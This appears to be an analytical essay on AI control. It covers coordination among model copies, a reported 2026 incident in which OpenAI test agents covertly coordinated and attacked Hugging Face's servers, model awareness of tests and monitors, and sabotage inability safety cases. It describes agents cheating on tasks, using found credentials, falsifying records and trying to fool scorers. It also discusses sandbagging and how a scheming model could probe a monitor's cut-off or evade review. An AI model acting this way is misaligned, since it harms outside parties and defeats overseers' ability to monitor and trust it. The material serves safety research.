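In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described how people coordinate without communicating. He asked students when and where they would go to meet a stranger in New York if they could not talk beforehand. Any time and place would work if both people chose it. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central station. Economists call such an option a focal point because it stands out to people who know that others are also trying to make a matching choice.

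*The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994) distinguished several reasons why two people might choose the same answer. They may happen to share a favourite, one may choose what they expect the other to favour, or both may look for a rule that singles out one option. The researchers asked some people simply to pick an answer and others to try to match an unseen partner. Those trying to match did so much more often than those who simply picked, so they were doing more than following their own tastes. *Focal points in pure coordination games* (1994), by the same researchers, found that people could use the options' labels to coordinate even when the options differed in no other way.

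Copies of one model might be able to coordinate just by sharing a favourite option. Suppose two instances must choose the same one of ten options. If both choose at random, they match 10 per cent of the time. If each instead picks the same favourite with probability 0.7 and spreads the other 0.3 evenly over the remaining nine options, they match 50 per cent of the time. Both pick the favourite with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and they match on some other option with probability 9 × (0.3/9)² = 0.01.

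The probability that all five instances pick the favourite is 0.7 to the power of 5, or about 17 per cent, and the probability that they all pick the same other option is close to zero.

| How each instance chooses among ten options | Two match | Five all match | Twenty all match |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 10% | 0.01% | almost never |
| Favourite with probability 0.7 | 50% | 17% | 0.08% |
| Favourite with probability 0.9 | 81% | 59% | 12% |
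| Favourite with probability 0.99 | 98% | 95% | 82% |

A favourite choice that makes two copies dangerous may therefore be of little use to 20. Real plans also involve more than one choice. If two copies must agree on the target, method and day, and they match on each independently with probability 0.5, they agree on all three only one time in eight.

These figures apply to harms that need every instance in a fixed group. A plan that needs any five of ten instances to pick the favourite succeeds 95 per cent of the time when each does so with probability 0.7. But each instance that takes part could also give the plan away. If each has a 5 per cent chance of being caught, the chance that at least one is caught rises from 23 per cent with five instances to 40 per cent with ten.

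### How well language models match

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) measured matching in more than 20 models. Its questions came from an experiment that Nicholas Bardsley, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden published in 2010, with about 50 participants in Amsterdam and Nottingham. One question offered a choice between Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. Participants either picked an option for themselves, guessed what a partner would choose, or tried to choose the same option as their partner. The models received the same three tasks, with another language model as the supposed partner. Each model answered each question 90 times, with the options in three orders.

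If m₁ of n answers are the first option, m₂ are the second and so on, the share of pairs that match is

Σⱼ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

The researchers multiplied this share by the number of options, so random choice would produce a score of 1. On a question with five options, a perfect score is 5.

| Task | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
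| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

The Llama column combines three versions of Meta's model and the Qwen column two versions of Alibaba's, so each column covers closely related models rather than exact copies. Identical copies might match more often. In Nottingham, people were clearly better at guessing and coordinating than a mixed group of models that also included OpenAI's open models. Aharon and colleagues found that using models from a single family improved matching substantially because their answers were less varied.

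The models matched each other's answers well even when nobody had asked them to. People's scores were 65 per cent higher in Amsterdam and 82 per cent higher in Nottingham on the "coordinate" task than on the "pick" task, while the two model families' scores were only 8 to 13 per cent higher. This suggests that the models matched mostly through shared habits rather than by reasoning about a partner. On a question about prizes, people matched 29 per cent of the time when they picked for themselves and 87 per cent when they tried to coordinate, mostly by choosing money. A pooled group of models matched 56 per cent of the time when picking and 54 per cent when trying to coordinate.

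Raising the reasoning level of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B did not improve its scores either, and sometimes lowered them. The model often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option in the list, which prevents coordination if the partner's list is in a different order. This habit would lead copies to the same choice if they read the same list, but often not if they were doing different jobs with different documents.

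Shared instructions can raise or lower coordination scores. Telling the models that they and their partner were both from the city raised Qwen's "coordinate" score for Amsterdam from 1.92 to 2.80. Advising them to choose the option most unlike the others lowered its score for Nottingham from 2.14 to 1.69.

These scores are harder to interpret for larger groups. The Nottingham questions described in the paper have five options each, so the Llama score of 2.50 means that pairs match half the time. If every question were alike, each instance would choose the same favourite about 69 per cent of the time, and five instances would all match about 16 per cent of the time. But pairs would also match half the time if instances always agreed on three-eighths of the questions and chose at random on the rest. Five instances would then all match 38 per cent of the time. An evaluator worried about a plan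 that needs five copies should therefore measure groups of five rather than extrapolate from pairs.

The experiments tested mostly models from 2024 and 2025 on harmless, one-off choices. Stronger models may coordinate better. In a separate bargaining game against recorded human choices, gpt-oss-120B agreed with its partners more often than the smaller gpt-oss-20B did, but extra reasoning again made no clear difference.

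A shared favourite also makes copies predictable. In the earlier vault game, suppose two copies must choose the same vault to succeed, and each tries the large one with probability 0.7 whatever the guard does. They choose the same vault 58 per cent of the time, and a guard who follows the maximin plan loses 1.66 on average. A guard who knows their habit can stay at the large vault all night and lose only when both copies go to the small one, so the average loss is 0.09 × 4 = 0.36. But if the copies can communicate and agree on the small vault, this guard loses 4.

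### The agents that found a channel

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated communicated with each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the events. The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days on site at OpenAI.

On 7 July OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Almost all the agents that later took part in the incident were copies of an unreleased research model, and about 5 per cent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had tasks that were unsolvable because the weakness they were supposed to exploit could not produce the required answer. They began looking for ways to cheat.

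By 17:00 UTC on 8 July, some agents were exchanging messages through shared software. About six hours later, another agent, unaware of this exchange, set up what became the main message board. Three hours after the board's first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The next morning, the agent that set up the board passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget, and the new agent became the main organiser.

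On 10 July an agent found working login credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Early the next day it found a way to read files on the company's servers, and hundreds of agents switched to the attack. By 16:00 on 11 July most of the traffic on the board was about Hugging Face. The agents mainly hoped to learn how OpenAI would score their work, partly because they wrongly believed that a scorer would check how they had obtained their answers.

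At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that the investigators identified as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process stopped them but do not know the cause. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. In all, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack.

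### How they divided the work

The main organiser sent hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. It gave projects to other agents, which passed parts of the work on. The investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work traceable to this organiser. During the attack, other agents took over coordination, and many participants specialised in one part of the attack. Agents also adopted rules for shared resources, such as naming an owner, asking others to hold off, or allowing time for a veto.

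Some agents put the group's interests ahead of their own tasks. The organiser had recruiters look for agents with little budget left and persuade them to run experiments that could end their own runs. Several of these volunteers crashed or finished early while supplying information to the rest. Many volunteers believed they had already failed and so had little to lose. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." But the agent that first proposed one of these kinds of experiment withdrew its own attempt after judging that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit.

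The agents also coordinated badly at times. Some ignored requests to hold off, one allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto before going ahead, and another accidentally impersonated a fellow agent. Their confident predictions about when their machines would restart were wrong. By 13 July they had not found the general way past the scorer they were looking for. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even a long-running single agent probably could not have, but find it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

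The evidence has other limits. The investigators used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text). These copies made errors, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying, and may have made the coordination look more impressive than it was. The investigators could not rule out that their analysis software, which ran on one of the models involved in the incident, deliberately deceived them. They estimate that their data cover slightly more than 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. They could not run the main model themselves, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation, which excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, although one OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some situations.

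### What it means for the opponent assumption

The incident makes it a bad default to assume that copies of a model will coordinate poorly. That assumption was reasonable in February 2026, when Bengio and colleagues reported that evidence of collusion between AI agents was limited. The incident also undermines the realistic setting in which copies communicate only through channels the company has given them. OpenAI had already wiped one unauthorised message board on 6 July, while responding to an earlier security problem, but a new set of agents was exchanging messages again less than a day after its first runs began.

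The agents could see traces of one another's activity in the shared software before any of them posted a message, and their later cooperation depended on tens of thousands of messages. The incident is therefore not evidence that copies can carry out a complex plan without a communication channel. A few details suggest that shared habits helped. Two agents separately invented the same kind of personal mailbox within about five hours, and agents often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense alone. The investigators think this may be because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. But the agents also faced the same practical problems with the same tools, and OpenAI reports that its agents had been using unauthorised boards in training since May, so they may have learned to look for one.

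The agents also showed no long-term plan against OpenAI. They were trying to pass their tests, and in the cases the investigators saw, agents that considered hiding their actions meant to fool an automated scorer, not people. Cooperation was also unusually easy because most of them had the same goal and could easily share whatever they found. Copies with a secret, longer-term aim would have to recognise which others shared it, and approaching the wrong one could expose them. However, more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in with little persuasion, even though many recognised that it was outside their assigned task.

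Finding the channel was the rarer step. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, only 6 per cent of them ever used the main board. But a single agent can open a channel for all the others. If 1 agent in 10,000 would open one, the chance that at least one does so is 86 per cent among 20,000 agents and 2 per cent among the coding company's 200 copies. But if the company starts 200 fresh copies every working day, it runs 50,000 in a year, and the chance rises above 99 per cent. The company could use measured matching rates for copies it has shown to be isolated. For copies that share software or storage, it would be safer to assume that they can find one another and divide the work, even if clumsily.

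## How much would a model know about the checks on it?

When copies of a model can exchange messages, anything one copy discovers about a safeguard can reach the rest. At the coding company, a copy could discover three things: the design, the settings and the selection. The design is that a monitor scores every change and engineers read the 50 with the highest scores. The settings are details the company can alter without changing the design, such as which features of a change raise its score. The selection is the list of changes the engineers will read today.

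Under the company's present rule, an opponent that can calculate its own score, and knows roughly what score reaches the top 50, can tell in advance whether engineers will read its change. If the engineers instead read 50 of the 1,000 changes at random, even an opponent that knows the rule perfectly can't predict which ones they will read, and its flawed change has a 5 per cent chance of being among them. Reading every twentieth change takes the same amount of work, but an opponent that notices the pattern can avoid review altogether.

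Suppose that when an opponent knows only the design, 60 per cent of its flawed changes score in the top 50 and 45 per cent score in the top 30. The table gives the chance that the engineers read one of its flawed changes.

| Changes the engineers read | Opponent knows the design | Opponent also knows the settings | Opponent also knows the selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 highest scores | 60% | 0% | 0% |
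| 30 highest scores, 20 of the rest at random | 46% | 2% | 0% |
| 50 at random | 5% | 5% | 0% |

An evaluator who assumes the opponent knows the settings would advise the company to ignore the scores and read changes at random. If the real model knew only the design, following that advice would reduce the chance of catching a flaw from 60 per cent to 5 per cent. Random reading does better against a plan that needs many flawed changes. If a plan needed 20, the engineers would read at least one of them about 64 per cent of the time.

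### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. One, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, the small secret that sets it up for particular messages. Another is that users should be able to change the key easily. An army that loses a cipher machine in battle cannot quickly replace every other machine like it, but it can issue new keys.

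The American mathematician Claude Shannon built this assumption into a mathematical theory in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). In his theory, the enemy knows the method and the probability of each key, but not which key is in use. Shannon expected the objection that real enemies often know less. He replied that if the enemy is unsure which of several methods is in use, the choice of method can count as part of the key, with a probability for each method. He also called the assumption "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because the enemy will probably find out the method eventually.

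The coding company could apply the first answer by treating its choice of monitor as a key. Suppose it has four monitors, each looking for different signs of sabotage, but can run only one, which it picks at random each day. An opponent that can hide a flaw from only one monitor at a time succeeds one time in four, even if it has studied all four in detail. But if the same way of hiding a flaw works against all four, picking at random adds no protection.

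An opponent can also learn about a key from its use. A simple substitution cipher, which replaces each letter with another, has about 4 × 10^26 possible keys, but Shannon estimated that about 30 letters of intercepted text are enough, in theory, to identify the right one. Perfect secrecy, in which the intercepted text reveals nothing about the message, requires new key material at least as fast as new messages. A monitor's settings are more like a reused key, because an opponent can learn a little about them whenever engineers send a change back, while a new random selection each day is closer to a fresh key.

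### Knowing the odds and knowing the draw

For games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, the minimax theorem supports the same division between what to reveal and what to hide. In the earlier game with two vaults, the maximin plan puts the guard at the large vault 71.4 per cent of the night. The thief then expects 2.857 units from either vault, so learning the odds does not help. But if the thief can see where the guard is standing, it always goes to the other vault. It takes 4 units when the guard is at the large vault and 10 units otherwise, an average of 5.71, which is twice as much.

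A guard who has not chosen the best odds does lose by revealing them. If the guard splits the night equally between the vaults, a thief that picks a vault at random takes an average of 3.5, while one that knows the odds goes to the large vault and takes an average of 5.

Most defenders and attackers do not have exactly opposed interests. In *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) asked whether such a defender needs to know if the attacker has studied the patrol schedule. If the attacker has not, the natural standard is a Nash equilibrium, in which each side's plan is a best response to the other's. They proved that the best schedule against an attacker who knows how likely each target is to be covered is also an equilibrium schedule, provided that the attacker hits only one target and the defender is free to cover fewer targets than a patrol could. Los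 Angeles airport's patrols meet these conditions. A defender who meets them can use the same schedule without estimating the chance that the attacker has studied it.

Hiding the guard's schedule can change the owner's loss even when the schedule stays the same. In the earlier game with an insured large vault, the guard spends 60 per cent of the night at that vault whether or not the thief knows the schedule. If the thief knows it and tries the large vault, the owner loses 0.4 on average. In the equilibrium where the thief does not see the schedule, it tries the small vault one time in 11, and the owner's average loss more than doubles, to 0.91. As before, the 0.4 figure depends on a thief that does not make mistakes.

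The result can fail when patrols come in fixed packages. Air marshals, for example, have to fly whole tours, so they cannot protect one flight without covering the others on the tour. Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random games for each of many combinations of patrols and resources. When the attacker made a single attack, the best schedule against an informed attacker was also an equilibrium schedule in more than 94 per cent of games, and the exceptions disappeared as the number of available tours grew.

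Failures were much more common when the attacker could hit several targets at once. In one of the paper's examples, a defender with one guard faces two simultaneous attacks on three targets. An attack on the most sensitive target costs the defender 10 units if it is guarded and 11 if not. An attack on either of the others costs 3 units if it is unguarded and nothing if it is guarded. When the attacker knows the odds that each target is guarded, the defender guards the sensitive one two-thirds of the time, which is just enough to divert both attacks to the others, and the average loss is 5. When the attacker cannot see the odds, guarding the sensitive target no longer diverts attacks and saves only 1 unit if one comes. The defender therefore leaves it unguarded, the attacker hits it, and the average loss is 12.5.

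The coding company could face this situation, because its 200 copies could attack several parts of the product together and their goals might not be exactly opposed to the company's. If the two sides' goals are exactly opposed, revealing the best odds doesn't hurt the defender, however many targets the opponent can attack. A check that works mainly by deterrence has to be visible to the opponent.

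### Can models tell when they are in a test?

Researchers have directly measured how well models can tell a test from real use, which is one part of what a model might know about the checks on it. In 2025 Needham and colleagues tested nine leading models on 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. A follow-up, *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), used 746 newer transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The researchers asked 12 models up to five questions about each transcript, choosing the questions that worked best for each model.

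Both studies report AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. A model that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The best result in the 2025 study was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of models working as agents. In the 2026 study, scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored higher than that company's older ones, so later models may well do better.

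If a model's ratings of tests and of real use followed bell curves of equal width, a model with a score of 0.89 could recognise 81 per cent of tests while mistaking 20 per cent of real use for tests. A schemer that acted only when it saw no sign of a test would then take 80 per cent of its opportunities in real use and 19 per cent of those in tests, so tests of its intentions would understate how often it acts in real use by a factor of about four.

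Models also suspect tests where there are none. Li and colleagues showed six models real coding conversations and asked two questions about each. About half the answers classified the conversation as a test. A cautious schemer with the same suspicions would pass up many real opportunities to misbehave. But asking about tests may make a model more suspicious, and the researchers could not tell whether the models answered honestly. They also did not measure how often models suspect a test without being asked, or whether models act on their suspicions.

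Developers' own reports on their models' abilities and risks, called system cards, offer some evidence on both points. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed that how often the model said it might be in a test rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's 2026 card, reports that the model mentioned tests more often than its recent predecessors, although one automated audit suggested the opposite and Anthropic appeared confident that the audit's results were wrong.

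For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with recognising a test. Thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the finding that this modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions, and had little effect on other measures. One explanation is that the model behaves better when it thinks someone is testing it. Anthropic also suggests that suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case that suspicion would help in real use too.

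A model that correctly concludes that a job is real still does not know how it is monitored, or whether an engineer will read its work. Predicting that would require it to work out how the monitor and the engineers behave, which is close to the skill of modelling an adversary that METR found weak in early 2026. METR based its assessment of capabilities on six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information from the companies, among other evidence. But an agent that can open the monitor's configuration file can read the settings without having to infer them.

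METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* covers 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions, leaving out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. In 25 cases the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs. The catalogue cannot include incidents that nobody noticed, and most of its incidents from real use come from one company's reports. It also predates the Hugging Face incident, in which Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications by the agents in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined.

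### A check that did not exist

The agents in that incident had a detailed but mistaken picture of how OpenAI would score them. Each had to break into a program by exploiting a particular weakness, then prove it by retrieving a piece of data. Within hours of starting their message board, the agents had found a general way to get the data without exploiting the weakness.

The agents did not trust this shortcut. They had concluded from a published paper about the test that a scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI had not set up such a check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers.

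Because of this belief, agents described anyone who had already seen an answer as "poisoned" and sometimes warned newcomers not to look. From the evening of 9 July until the attack on Hugging Face began, agents used the board mostly to work on ways to defeat the scoring process, largely because of the imagined check. The attack grew out of this work.

The agents also made the opposite error. Many wanted to alter the record of their actions but showed no interest in altering their written reasoning, which a scorer with the full record could also have read. One agent wondered whether its thoughts were being logged at all. Wijk and colleagues, who later read the agents' reasoning, are not sure why the agents thought this way.

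The agents knew the design of the test from the published paper, but not OpenAI's settings. They also had little chance to correct their mistake by trial, because an agent's run ended when it submitted an answer. Their ignorance helped protect the scoring by keeping them from using a shortcut that would have worked, but it harmed Hugging Face. An evaluator who assumes the opponent is ignorant therefore also has to consider what it might do to find out more.

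### Which secrets to count on

A scheming model at the coding company could learn about the monitor by trial, as well as from published research and files it can open at work. Suppose the monitor scores changes from 0 to 100, engineers read every change above a fixed cut-off, and a copy of the model can see its own scores and which of its changes the engineers read. Each well-chosen change halves the range in which the cut-off could lie, so seven are enough to locate it to within one point. All seven can be harmless, so the engineers would have nothing to catch. The search takes longer if the company hides the scores or which changes the engineers have read.

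These possibilities favour testing against an opponent that knows the design and settings. The result of such a test remains valid after a leak, whereas a result that depends on the opponent's ignorance could become worthless without anyone at the company noticing. The drawback, shown in the table, is that this assumption turns a monitor that catches 60 per cent of flaws into one that catches none. The July agents also spent days acting on a false belief about the checks despite having hundreds of collaborators, which suggests that a capable model can remain ignorant for some time.

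An evaluator can treat the choice of settings as Shannon treated the key, and give partial credit for keeping it secret. The company could list the settings it is prepared to use, decide how often to use each, and tell the red team both, but not which setting is in use that day. The miss rate would then reflect the protection that comes from changing the settings, without assuming that the opponent doesn't know the options. Shannon's idea of full knowledge did not include the key, so a red team that also sees the day's choice is playing a stronger opponent than his.

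Relying on a secret design is risky, because many people have to know the design and replacing it is slow and expensive. Settings are quicker to replace, but only a limited number work well, and the company needs to measure the miss rate for each. Settings stay secret only while copies of the model cannot read them or infer them from feedback, so the company would need to change them faster than copies could plausibly learn them.

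The selection is the easiest to protect if the company draws it after the model has submitted its changes. The model can then no longer choose a different hiding place, unless it can edit or withdraw a submitted change, predict the random numbers or tamper with the list. The company can more easily check whether a copy has the access to do any of these things than find out what the model knows.

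## Can a measured weakness be relied on?

Anyone who tests safeguards against a realistic opponent needs evidence about the model's skill as well as its access and knowledge, because every limit on that opponent's skill is a claim that the real model can't do something. Such a claim rests on an inability argument, which has four steps:

1. Serious harm would require a particular skill.
2. The model does badly on tests of that skill.
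3. The tests brought out the model's best performance.
4. The model will not gain the skill while anyone is relying on the result.

The coding company might argue that its model is too clumsy to hide a flaw from an experienced engineer. It has the model hide 200 flaws in sample programs, and engineers find 190 of them. The company still may not be able to rely on this result. Its engineers carefully read only 50 of the day's 1,000 changes, so they may never look at the one with the flaw. The sample programs may be short and unfamiliar, and the model may hide flaws better in the code it works on all day. The model may have done badly because the testers gave it one attempt with a simple instruction, or because it was trying to do badly. The result also may not hold next month if the company installs a newer model or gives this one a memory that lasts from job to job.

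If each of the four steps had an independent 90 per cent chance of being right, all four would be right only 66 per cent of the time. The model might well be harmless even if a step were wrong, but the argument would no longer be a reason to believe it.

### Does serious harm need the skill?

In 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an inability argument about scheming for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They claimed that to cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning some grasp of what it is and the circumstances it is running in. They used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

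Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined the argument from outside the company in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers together spent about four months of working time on it. They used Assurance 2.0, a framework for building and examining safety cases. To counter the bias of people defending their own work, they tried to show that the model was unsafe to deploy. Each reviewer read the case alone before the group compared notes. They then worked out for themselves how the model could cause severe harm, checked the logic of every step, weighed the test results and wrote three counterarguments.

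The DeepMind paper did not define severe harm, so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They then looked for cases in which people had caused great harm without exceptional stealth. In two such cases, a single change got through ordinary controls. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after it installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes.

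Knight Capital's loss is less than half of the reviewers' threshold, so only CrowdStrike is a full counterexample. Both were also accidents, so they show that one bad change can be enough, but not how easily someone could make one on purpose. Still, a saboteur who needs only one change doesn't need to stay hidden for months, and may not mind being caught after the damage is done. The coding company's model could be hopeless at a long secret campaign and still be good enough to plant one ordinary-looking bug.

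DeepMind labelled its evidence for the stealth requirement "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short analogy with human employees, whom oversight has historically kept from sabotaging their companies unless they were extremely skilled. The reviewers also described how the present model could contribute to harm without causing it directly. It could weaken the developer's safety infrastructure, either on purpose or because people rely on the model too much, and a more capable successor could then take advantage.

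How much skill a model needs to cause harm also depends on the defences against it. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low, though not fully negligible, risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. One reason it gave was that Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) objected that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the complexity of sabotaging safety research or poisoning a future model's training data. METR thought such sabotage could conceivably be within reach of existing systems if no precautions were taken.

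This is a problem for a company that uses a measured weakness to decide how much monitoring it needs. If the coding company drops a check because its model is too clumsy to evade it, the model no longer has to evade that check, so its clumsiness hinders it less. The company has to repeat the first step of the argument using the safeguards it will actually run.

METR assessed four companies' internal agents in February and March 2026. It thought small rogue deployments plausible, but concluded that the agents could not hide one of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or keep it running through a high-priority effort to shut it down. Because these limits depend on the company's response, the conclusion is much less useful to a company that would not notice something amiss and investigate.

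METR had unusually good access for this exercise, including the models' unedited reasoning. The companies had no right to approve the report as a whole, but they could redact their own non-public information or leave the project without anyone announcing it. METR also acknowledges leaving out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't particularly relevant to the core assessment. It tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

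### What a poor test result shows

Barrett and colleagues judged DeepMind's tests by asking whether the results would be more likely if the model lacked the ability than if it had it. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not robustly show expert human stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the stealth that would matter in real use. For situational awareness, support was likewise moderate for the claim about the tested behaviours and weak for the claim about the ability itself.

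Part of the gap comes from what the tests covered. The reviewers thought the situational-awareness tests were narrow and the stealth tests were less independent than their number suggested. They also could not tell whether the claim was about the bare model or about a model with tools, long-term memory and the context it accumulates at work. A model that loses track of a plan in an hour-long test may be able to follow it if it can save notes.

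DeepMind's argument seems to have some redundancy, because under its theory the absence of either ability would be enough. If each ability were absent with probability 90 per cent, independently, at least one would be absent with probability 99 per cent. But one fault can invalidate both sets of tests. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the model has both abilities and is hiding them. Even if the 99 per cent figure holds in the other 95 per cent of cases, the overall probability that at least one ability is absent falls to about 94 per cent. More tests with the same possible fault would not bring it back up.

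The reviewers go further and argue that tests of a model's behaviour can't by themselves give the assurance that a high-stakes deployment requires. That is a demanding standard, and they were unsure whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or meant it only as research. They praised its clear argument and DeepMind's decision to publish the tests, and they attributed the gaps to the state of the field. A control evaluation also relies less on an inability argument than DeepMind did, because the safeguards remain in place and the argument only rules out some of the attacks they must stop. If the argument is wrong, the estimated miss rate is too low, but the company still has a monitor and engineers.

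### Did the tests bring out the model's best?

Evaluators can underestimate a model by spending too little on testing it. Anthropic's pilot report said that Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that required more than tens of minutes of independent work. METR replied that the published results did not include very expensive methods, such as making 1,000 attempts and taking the consensus. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, the majority answer from 1,000 attempts will almost always be right. METR thought it plausible that such methods could make Opus 4 reliable at many software tasks of an hour or more.

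METR did not think this made Opus 4 dangerous, because the methods would be costly and impractical, and reliable work on hour-long tasks would probably still be far short of what sabotage required. But a test has to allow for any extra effort the model could draw on once deployed. METR asked Anthropic to confirm that the model had no undisclosed advantages of this kind, such as a scratchpad shared between many instances. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 built something close to a shared scratchpad.

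Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, is harder to allow for. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack a dangerous skill. A model with the skill passes the test 90 per cent of the time if it tries its best, and a model without the skill always fails.

| Chance that a skilled model would hide the skill | Chance that a model which fails has the skill |
|---|---|
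| 0% | 9% |
| 30% | 27% |
| 100% | 50% |

In the last row the evaluator has learned nothing from the test.

Anthropic had two replies to this worry. The first was that it had tried hard to train Opus 4 to perform better and more reliably, and that holding back under such training would be difficult. The second was that a model which seemed unreliable would get less work and fewer chances for sabotage, so pretending to be unreliable would serve few of its goals.

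METR accepted neither argument as it stood. If the training had concentrated on short tasks, a model could have done its best on those and still held back on long ones, which matter for a complicated plot. A model might also gain by hiding its abilities until it had a better opportunity or more capable successors, or by misleading researchers about the longer-term trend. METR classed both points as minor, and the training argument could be good for a model whose developer documents which tasks it trained on. The incentive argument seems weaker, because a patient schemer would give up only a few early opportunities it had no plans to use.

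To underperform on purpose, a model must recognise a test and know which result would suit it. A model with no situational awareness could not do this, so showing that a model lacks it would be a reason to trust the other tests. A poor score on a test of situational awareness is not enough to show this, because a model that was aware and hiding it would also score poorly. METR recommended training a copy of the model to do well on such tests, which would give the copy a reason to show what it can do.

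Reading the model's reasoning could also expose an attempt to underperform. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR mostly agreed, but thought that recognising a test or keeping quiet about a goal might be simple enough to do without written reasoning. It also thought a model could learn to do either in training.

The review also shows how much depends on facts only the developer has. METR asked Anthropic whether it had trained the model in ways that could make its written reasoning misleadingly innocent. Anthropic first answered that any such pressure had been negligible, then investigated further, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report. METR wanted to check the company's other answers by interviewing staff who had not seen them. It managed to interview one person and found no substantial inconsistencies.

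### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

METR's review of the pilot report listed three significant and nine minor issues, but METR still agreed that the risk was low, partly because of experience with earlier models and Opus 4's "very limited capabilities". When a model is far too weak to carry out a serious plot, an argument with several flaws can still have a correct conclusion.

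Later models have less of this protection. Anthropic's claim about tens of minutes dates from October 2025. In March 2026 METR tested an early version of the company's Claude Mythos Preview and estimated its 50 per cent time horizon at 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. This horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The two figures are not directly comparable, since a model can complete half of its long tasks and still be unreliable. But evaluators could not have assumed that the earlier claim held for the newer model.

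Reviews from 2026 contain similar objections. METR (2026) found weak reasoning in several places in Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concluded that the section on AI doing AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey about use of the model, and METR thought its small sample, coarse questions and framing made it poor evidence about the level of risk.

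Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, still begins its case on misalignment by claiming inability: its models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". It lists as limitations that these capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes and may change suddenly with scale. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", and its best task-based tests of AI research ability had saturated. Once a model passes the hardest tasks in a test, the test can no longer show that the model lacks the skill, even if the model does lack it.

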